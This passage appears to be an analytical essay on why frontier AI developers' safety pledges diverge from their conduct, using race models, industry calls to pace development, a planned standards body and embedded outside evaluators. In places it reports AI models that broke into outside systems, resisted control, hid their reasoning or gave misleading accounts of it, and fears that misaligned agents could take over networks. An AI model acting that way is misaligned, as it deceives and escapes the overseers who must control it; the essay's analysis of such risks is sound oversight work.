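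The last difference is that a developer can rewrite the capability threshold in its own framework, though it can't move the true danger point. In the Magdeburg experiment, a wheel set the threshold and no player could change it. A company usually has less to lose by weakening a promise than by breaking it, because it avoids both the fine and the accusation. Competition should therefore widen the goal-to-pledge gap more than the pledge-to-conduct gap. The record so far fits this. The AI Safety Index found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, while almost all the alleged breaches remain disputed.

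These differences have opposing effects, so the student experiments alone can't predict what AI developers will do. Several researchers have built models of the AI race itself.

### What a lone racer gains

The models differ mainly in how much a party gains by racing while its rival holds back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual view with the payoffs below, then argues against it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. The numbers are one party's payoffs, and only their order matters.

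| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better in both columns, so both parties race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and Dasdan believes that AI development is one too. He also believes it will be harder to control than nuclear weapons were, because verification is harder and more actors can enter. His conclusion follows if racing is each party's best choice whatever the others do, but the other researchers dispute that premise. He calls his article a preliminary working paper.

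If racing alone is dangerous enough to lower the 4 in the table to 2.5, a party prefers to hold back when it expects its rival to do so, but still races when it expects its rival to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma. It is a coordination game, so mutual restraint is stable once each side expects the other to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman write about states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from two assumptions they share with advocates of racing, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and put their survival first. On those assumptions, they argue, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A technology that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten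 its own developer if control failed, and whoever commanded it would hold enough power at home to end a democracy. A state that understood these dangers would race only if it expected others to.

That argument applies only partly to companies. A company that falls behind risks losing profits rather than being conquered, and its rivals do not attack its data centres. Katzke and Futerman also rely on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI, but a commercial developer's dangerous model is often the same model it sells.

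Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a party's own choice affects what its rival does. Even if racing is the best reply to a rival that is certain to race, few rivals are certain to race, and racing makes them more likely to do so.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a loss of control must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause for safety. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, can be many times larger.

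A simplified case shows how the answer depends on C. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone is sure to win unless a catastrophe occurs.

- If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5.
- If one races alone, it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C.

Racing alone is the better choice only if

0.85 − 0.15C > 0.5, which means C < 2.33

If the rival races anyway, the state that pauses loses its chance of winning while the 15 percent risk remains, so it does better to race too. The two states are therefore in a prisoners' dilemma below 2.33 and a coordination game above it. A modest change in one number changes which game they are in, as it does at the dividing line in the Magdeburg experiments.

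The full model has two more outcomes. In one, the harm is so great that a state does best to pause even while its rival races. In the other, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one sees a chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues also find that a state is more willing to pause if it is unsure how much capability superintelligence would take, because it can't be confident of winning. Uncertainty about where catastrophe begins had the opposite effect on the students.

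In their preprint about states, Roussel and colleagues write that the room for a moratorium currently seems limited. They expect it to grow because people increasingly regard uncontrolled AI as dangerous. But much of their evidence comes from polls and open letters, which do not show what a government or a board would give up to avoid the danger.

### A model with two companies

The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to the developers' situation because its players are two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its technology, from a full stop to maximum speed. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' maximum. A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and it ends both firms'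 profits permanently.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Two firms that slow to the speed of safety together give up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Fudenberg and Koh compare these amounts with λ, a single number for the risk of disaster in a race:

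- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no lasting agreement to keep pace with safety is stable.
- If λ lies between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle region. If both pace from a level start, each can expect profits of 0.40 relative to its profit at the start. If both race, each can expect about 0.345. A firm with a small lead that slows down for a while against a rival that keeps racing gets 0.340. Both firms would clearly gain if both paced, but neither wants to slow down alone, even though it would lose little by doing so.

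Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater or firms are more patient. A firm would also be more willing to slow down if it cared about harm to the public as well as its own profits. In this model, a race is therefore not inevitable, but sensible companies could still get stuck in one.

Secrecy makes the race harder to escape. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn about each other's progress only when a model is deployed, so a firm can break an agreement and build up a lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers and a constant risk of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, the value of cheating under their formula is 0.345 if the rival notices at once, which is less than the 0.40 from keeping the agreement. As the rival takes longer to notice, the value of cheating rises towards 0.417 and eventually exceeds 0.40. Pacing can be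 sustained however long the delay only if the risk is above the upper limit.

The delay occurs in this industry. Rivals could not judge how far ahead OpenAI was with the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

None of these models uses measured values for the companies' profits or for their own estimates of the danger. So the models can show which game the developers would be in if the risk were high or low, but not which game they are in. The developers' conduct gives some indication.

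### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei used the letter's phrase in his essay of September 12 and gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

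He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this whatever the others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

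Amodei expected that a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Pacing together differs from slowing alone in the same way in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and describing this as a main topic of recent discussion at his company. Altman also promised to adopt embedded evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

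Musk's version would leave much of the problem in place. If companies hold back releases but keep developing, their most capable models stay internal for longer, and rivals find it harder to see who is ahead. His version also would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened in testing.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) summarises Meta's position as leaving each company responsible for the safety of its own products. One would expect this from a company behind the leaders, but Musk endorsed the call even though his company is also behind. Leaders may also favour restraint because government intervention could protect established firms and their profits, according to critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite. The replies alone don't show whether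 leaders sincerely want safety or want to stay in front.

### What the companies then did

Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken its own first steps towards the principles he was proposing for legislation. At the same time, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development.

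OpenAI's training pause in September and its decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra both followed problems with its own models. These decisions count against the view that racing is always in a developer's interest, since OpenAI accepted delays without any promise that its rivals would wait. They also don't show that the companies had begun to cooperate. After the July incident OpenAI faced investigations and lawsuits, which gave it enough reason to be careful whatever Anthropic or Google did.

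Some of the companies' promises also require greater sacrifices than others. Two companies agreed almost at once to let evaluators in, which takes some staff time and exposes some secrets. Slowing down could make a company lose its lead, and both left that to a future agreement or law. The students in Magdeburg behaved in much the same way, contributing many of their cheap chips and keeping most of the expensive ones. The similarity is suggestive, but a company that waits for the law before it limits its speed may also be avoiding illegal collusion with its rivals.

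Thezvi proposed a way for restraint to spread without an agreement. After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1, he suggested that Anthropic, which he considered ahead, should hold its own larger models until about the end of the year unless OpenAI or someone else caught up. He advised against announcing the pause because a public commitment could raise legal problems. But an unannounced pause is a weak signal, since rivals can't tell it from an ordinary gap between releases.

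Amodei also describes competition that favours safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He concedes that it works best for the leading company, although leading also speeds up the whole field. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, so it is hard to say how strong the effect is. It probably works better for practices that applicants can see than for a delay that costs revenue.

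### Making restraint pay

If competition causes the gap, appeals to responsibility will do little, and the remedy is to change what each company gains by going ahead. In the Magdeburg game with the widest range, a player came out 80 cents ahead by keeping an expensive chip. A certain fine of more than 80 cents per chip would have made it best to keep the promise. The same condition applies to any penalty:

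probability of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the promise

California's fines look too small to deter developers from skipping safeguards. Suppose a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that has full duties under SB 53, can release a model a month early by skipping a safeguard. If the model raises revenue by 10 percent, the extra month brings in about $4.2 million. A single maximum fine of $1 million would not deter the company even if it were certain to be fined.

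Barrett and Dannenberg suggested trade restrictions and technical standards as better tools for climate policy than promises to cut emissions. Under a trade restriction, a country that stays outside an agreement loses access to markets. The nearest equivalent for AI is a rule that only compliant companies may operate in a country. Australia announced such a plan on November 10, 2026, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). To operate there, frontier developers would have to secure their models, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and publish safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these requirements.

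If the company in the example earned 5 percent of its revenue in a country that shut it out, it would lose $25 million a year, about six times its gain from the early release. Australia alone may not be worth that much to a large developer, but each additional country with the same rule increases the revenue a developer would lose by being shut out. The Australian government has not yet published a bill, a starting date or the thresholds for which companies would be covered.

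A technical standard, by contrast, becomes more attractive as more companies adopt it. If large customers and insurers came to expect certified models, a developer without a certificate would lose business without anyone having to punish it. A common minimum threshold for capabilities, of the kind Anterola and colleagues propose, could be part of such a standard. It would give companies a line they can all see and stop any one of them from gaining an advantage by moving its own, though it would not show where the true danger lies. But crossing the agreed line does not in itself cause a catastrophe, so a company still has a reason to cross it unless it would lose something by doing so.

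Conditional promises, such as Anthropic's pledge to delay in some cases if its competitors are careful, suit a coordination game because they remove the fear of being the only one to slow down. But in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies that each wait for the other to slow down first will keep racing. Companies also have to be able to check each other. Embedded evaluators could help, but only if their findings reach rivals, a standards body or the public soon enough.

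A law that binds every developer would not depend on trust. Amodei's November outline for US legislation includes limits on speed, meant to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. A government can impose such limits without the legal risk that competitors face when they agree to slow down. The politics are unfavourable for now. Alberto reports that after Amodei's first essay, President Trump rejected slowing down, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

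### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The most concrete attempt at coordination is a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed one in July, and OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with its two rivals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modeled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

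Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted the federal government involved. The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, which relays The Information's reporting. The White House had considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

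According to the same account, SAFA would

- support outside testing of models before deployment;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

The third task is directly relevant to the gap between what developers pledge and what they do, because it would let someone other than the developer say, before a release, what a clause requires. Nobody could do that in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

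In late September the founders had not decided who would lead SAFA, whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide testing with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. There was apparently no public sign of a launch by early December. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to competitors.

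Leaving Meta out matters if competition is the problem, because a capable rival outside the agreement gives members a reason to quit. The comparison with FINRA is also limited, because American law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, and a broker it expels can lose the right to do business. A voluntary body has no such power unless customers or governments insist on membership.

Voluntary promises have meanwhile kept multiplying. On December 4, 2026, King Charles presented principles for AI at a reception attended by executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. The principles include shared responsibility for foreseeable harms but are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

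### What would count against this explanation

Competition as an explanation needs to be tested against evidence that could refute it, because it can seem to fit whatever developers do. If they race, we can say they were in a prisoners' dilemma, and if they slow down, we can say the danger turned it into a coordination game. Both outcomes are possible in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, so neither would refute the model.

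Timing is one way to test whether competition is the cause. If companies weaken their promises because of rivals, they should do so more often when a rival has just caught up or is about to release a model. A reader could compare the dates of framework revisions and disputed releases with the dates of competitors' launches. If the two were unrelated over many cases, competition would be a poor explanation. There are too few cases for a firm answer yet, and Anthropic's statement that it changed its policy partly because of competitors is evidence about only one revision.

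A second test is to look at promises that take almost no effort to keep. The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards are an example, since publishing a tier takes hardly any time and gives a rival little help. Competition could still be involved if a tier would have triggered expensive safeguards, but otherwise the omission looks more like a failure of the company's own procedures.

The strongest test of whether competition is the main cause would be a binding rule for all the leading developers, with reliable inspection and a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it. A company that complied would then no longer fall behind. If developers still missed the requirement as often as before, competition could not be the main cause. If they began to meet it, that would support the explanation, although a company might also improve simply because inspectors were watching.

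Some observations would help only to choose between the models. If one company kept racing after every rival had verifiably slowed down, that would count against the trust dilemma but fit a prisoners' dilemma. If a company repeatedly paused to its own disadvantage while its rivals kept going, that would count against the prisoners' dilemma, provided the company had no private reason to stop, such as a lawsuit or a faulty product. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 do not meet that condition.

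## Finding the cause in decisions inside a company

A developer with no rivals could still release a model that its own framework should have stopped. Because the company judges its own compliance, it may read unclear rules in its own favour. Its managers may care more about revenue or a launch date than about following the rules. The company may also have had a good reason to depart from a rule, in which case the decision was not a failure.

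### Judging its own model

Frameworks leave many questions open, such as whether a target counts as hardened or a safeguard as sufficient. A company often answers them when it has a finished model and customers waiting. Nobody has to lie for the answers to lean towards release. Suppose a release depends on four doubtful readings, and a neutral reader would decide each in favour of release half the time. The chance that all four go that way is

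0.5^4 ≈ 6 percent

If the company leans a little and decides each one in its own favour 70 percent of the time, the chance becomes

0.7^4 ≈ 24 percent

The release is now almost four times as likely, although an outsider could hardly fault any single reading.

The best-documented case of an uncertain reading concerns whether AI progress has doubled in speed, which can trigger Anthropic's remaining pledge to delay. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

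Whether this reaches the threshold depends on the reading. As Anterola and colleagues describe the rule, it is enough that progress has doubled and that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. METR's central estimate meets that description. On a stricter reading, AI's contribution alone has to double the pace. If the causes of the acceleration simply add up, AI accounts for

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times

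the earlier pace, which falls short.

Estimates of the acceleration also depend on the choice of evidence. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its Haiku 5.5 system card. Using the same kind of benchmark index, METR got 1.9 because it included models Anthropic had not released. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

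According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was right that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Based on METR's acceleration report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Such a classification can determine whether the company is obliged to delay.

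This supports the self-assessment explanation, since an outsider with access to internal records was apparently more willing than the company to say that a threshold had been crossed. It is not evidence of bad faith, because the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold and Anthropic had invited METR to look.

Companies have not always resolved doubts in favour of release. Anthropic took the stricter view for Claude Opus 4, as did OpenAI for the cyber abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, but both companies had the matching safeguards ready. OpenAI read its rule in its own favour on misalignment safeguards, which critics said it lacked. Companies may be stricter when doing so requires little of them, but these cases are too few to establish a pattern.

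### Commercial pressure and safety culture

For three and a half years, David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for OpenAI's launches, including twelve for frontier models. He also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework. On October 3, 2026, the week he resigned, he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argues that this approach makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable. In passages quoted by thezvi, he says frontier developers should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one human error cannot lead to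 disaster. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience making aircraft or reactors safe. He also believes that making more capable models behave well when nobody is watching requires new science as well as more care.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices suited to the models of a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

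Achiam's agreement carries some weight because he had little to gain from it. Robinson says that OpenAI takes too little care as it moves from one launch to the next, but in the reported passages he does not name a release that broke the framework he helped write. A company could follow its framework exactly and still deserve that criticism, so his testimony is at least as relevant to the goal-to-pledge gap as to the pledge-to-conduct gap.

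Older testimony contains a more direct example of a broken promise. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, which was to prevent AI from disempowering or destroying humanity. Tech Brew, citing The New Yorker, reports that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, at most a tenth of the amount promised. If those figures are right, an ambiguous threshold cannot explain the shortfall, because the pledge specified an amount. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 with a complaint much like Robinson's.

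The most recent account, which also covers Anthropic, is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, those models had been hard or even impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

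OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and gave the example of delaying a recent model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article contains no response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

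With two dozen sources, the worry is unlikely to be confined to a few disgruntled people. But the sources are anonymous, and they fear a future decision. The companies said they had struggled to make these models safe and had not released them, which is so far what a framework should produce. Grande (2026) reported for Law360 that on November 30 the leaders of both companies cited their own voluntary pauses when they called for tighter rules.

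A company can face commercial pressure even without competitors, because its investors want revenue. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and its shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the day Mills' article appeared. But no public record connects the share price, or any investor's demand, to a decision about a model.

Weak safety culture and commercial pressure would also lead a company to skip different safety steps. A company that puts profit first should skip the most expensive steps and keep the cheap ones. Hiring a few engineers from aviation or nuclear power would cost OpenAI very little compared with a training run. If it never hired any, as Robinson's account suggests, overconfidence is a more natural explanation than commercial pressure.

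The time allowed for testing is one of the few signs of pressure that outsiders sometimes see. According to Antena 3's *Profitul devine mai important decât siguranța pentru companiile din domeniul AI*, CNBC reported in 2025 that OpenAI had run its risk tests for o1 on earlier versions of the model than the one it released. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the tested versions were nearly final and that later changes were minor. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, which may be enough time to test some abilities but not others. A race could also produce a tight schedule, so the schedule is weak evidence about which kind of pressure was at work.

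### When a departure may be justified

A company writes its thresholds before it has seen the models they apply to, so some will turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic found with its rule on novel weapons. Keeping a rule that covers too many models would waste effort on harmless ones and might lead staff to ignore the framework. A company that corrects the rule and explains why is arguably doing what a careful organisation should.

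An earlier change by Anthropic is harder to classify. In its first policy, from September 2023, the company promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having fully defined ASL-4. The policy then in force gave capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had promised.

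Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and said it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. The change came seven months before the release, so Anthropic is less likely to have made it to get this particular model out. But the company's main version history did not explicitly mention the promise it had dropped, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. A reader could reasonably accept the revision as legitimate and still think Anthropic should have announced it more clearly.

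A developer may also argue that holding a model back adds risk. Some insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in supports this claim, since one of the models involved was unreleased.

However, giving the public access to an internal model does not make it less dangerous. The statement is an argument for protecting a model earlier, and the spokesperson used it that way, saying that Anthropic's responsibility starts in training. To justify a release, a company would have to show that the release prevents more harm than the new users add.

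One possible benefit of releasing a model is that the company learns from it. In an exchange quoted by thezvi, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepted that some things can be learned only from experience. He objected to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up shipping but not learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a success, and that if developers have now found it too dangerous to scale models much further, they learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage's distinction can be applied in practice because system cards often list the flaws a company knew about at release.

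Another benefit of deployment is that outsiders can see what AI can do. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was higher than the company's published one because METR included unreleased models. If developers kept their best models to themselves, the public would underestimate how fast AI was improving. But developers could publish test results without releasing the models, so this is a better argument for disclosure than for deployment.

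### Records that would separate the explanations

A single release can fit any of these explanations, so an investigator would mostly need dated documents from inside the company to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | What an outsider can see today |
|---|---|---|
| The company read its own rules generously | Dated classifications, including drafts, with the reason for each doubtful reading; a second reading by someone with no stake in the release | The final classification, if the company publishes one; METR's review of Anthropic's August report |
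| Pressure or weak culture outweighed the rule | Launch dates set before testing ended; time allowed for tests; written dissent and who overruled it; waivers of required safeguards | Testimony from staff; occasional details of testing periods |
| The departure was justified | An analysis from before the decision that compares releasing the model with holding it back | Version histories, and reasons that companies often publish together with the change |

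The order of events would often settle whether pressure or ambiguity caused a decision. If evaluators first wrote that a model had reached a threshold and changed that finding after managers set a launch date, pressure would be the likely cause. If every draft called the result unclear, the ambiguity was probably genuine. A justified departure should have a written argument that predates the decision and could have reached the opposite conclusion. Justified revisions should also sometimes make the rules stricter.

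OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases call for a record of dissenting views but don't require the company to publish it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may bring some internal records into court. Staff could also supply records. However, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time Robinson left, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Whether or not they had, the dismissals may make other employees more hesitant to share documents.

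### METR's staff at Anthropic

An outside evaluator working inside the company could see these records as staff create them. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Under the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question them without revealing what Anthropic removed. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

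Those terms are better than what Anthropic and OpenAI first sought, which Reuters reported was significant control over what reviewers could publish. The terms are also better than those of METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 a month earlier, which let Anthropic review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. METR said it had not designed that test to verify compliance with any threshold.

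METR's embedded staff could give a second opinion on a doubtful classification, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them. But Anthropic chose the evaluator, and the reported terms don't let METR stop a release. Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors in large banks, and Krell replies that banks get teams of inspectors.

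The main published results so far are METR's November 5 reports on AI research at Anthropic. They come from a review that began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had apparently published nothing from the embedded arrangement by early December. METR's investigation of incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems is also separate.

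In the November reports, access allowed METR to reach a conclusion about a threshold that was not simply the company's own. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

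McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because publishing the evidence could worsen the danger METR was assessing. But a safety reason and a commercial reason support the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which mattered more.

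Anthropic could redact any non-public information in that review. The embedded arrangement is supposed to allow much less redaction. Its first report will show whether redactions stay within the narrower limits when the evidence is commercially valuable.

### Paid evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

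The objection is sound even if everyone at Faculty is scrupulous. A paid evaluator that writes a damaging report risks losing its fee, but Accenture would also risk the joint business, which may be worth far more. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture therefore has a stronger reason than METR to be lenient, and outsiders are less likely to notice if it is. Unpaid nonprofits avoid the financial conflict, but they still need the company's goodwill to keep their access.

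In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. Meta signed even though it is not expected to be in the first round of assessments by the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes the accord as a promise to "self-police", and Tom's Guide stresses that the companies still largely control what outsiders can examine and publish. An auditor appointed on those terms could help a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but would do little about managers who put a launch first, since they could limit what the auditor looks at.

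The US government also tests models before release, but the public learns little from it. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days beforehand. As of September, the testing framework was confidential, and neither the government nor developers had to publish results or disclose whether a company had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process productive, but outsiders can't use the review to judge the release without knowing the standard or the result.

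### The legal incentive to promise less

California's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks is the only one of these remedies that carries a fine. It works best when a company has ignored its own clear rule under pressure, and poorly when a company interprets its rules in its own favor. It may even encourage companies to write vague rules.

Suppose a company is choosing between a clause that forbids release unless safeguards stop 95 percent of requests in a standard set of jailbreak tests and one that requires only that safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. Releasing a model whose safeguards stop 91.5 percent, the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in its own tests, would clearly breach the first clause, but lawyers could argue for years about whether it breached the second. By choosing the second clause, the company can avoid most of its legal risk without changing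 how safe the model is.

Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge to pause less than eight weeks after California's law took effect. The timing suggests the law may have influenced the decision, though Anthropic didn't cite legal risk as a reason and had reasons to loosen the pledge before the law existed. The law requires developers to publish and justify material changes, which makes a retreat visible but doesn't penalise it. It also doesn't address a clause that was vague from the start.

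A legal minimum for what a framework must contain would remove much of this incentive, because a company could no longer reduce its risk by deleting the number. Robinson's criticism suggests that this approach also has a limit. He wants the stronger incentives for safety to come from outside the companies, but he also thinks rules and laws cannot replace a culture of care. A fixed minimum would not cover dangers that nobody had foreseen when legislators wrote it.
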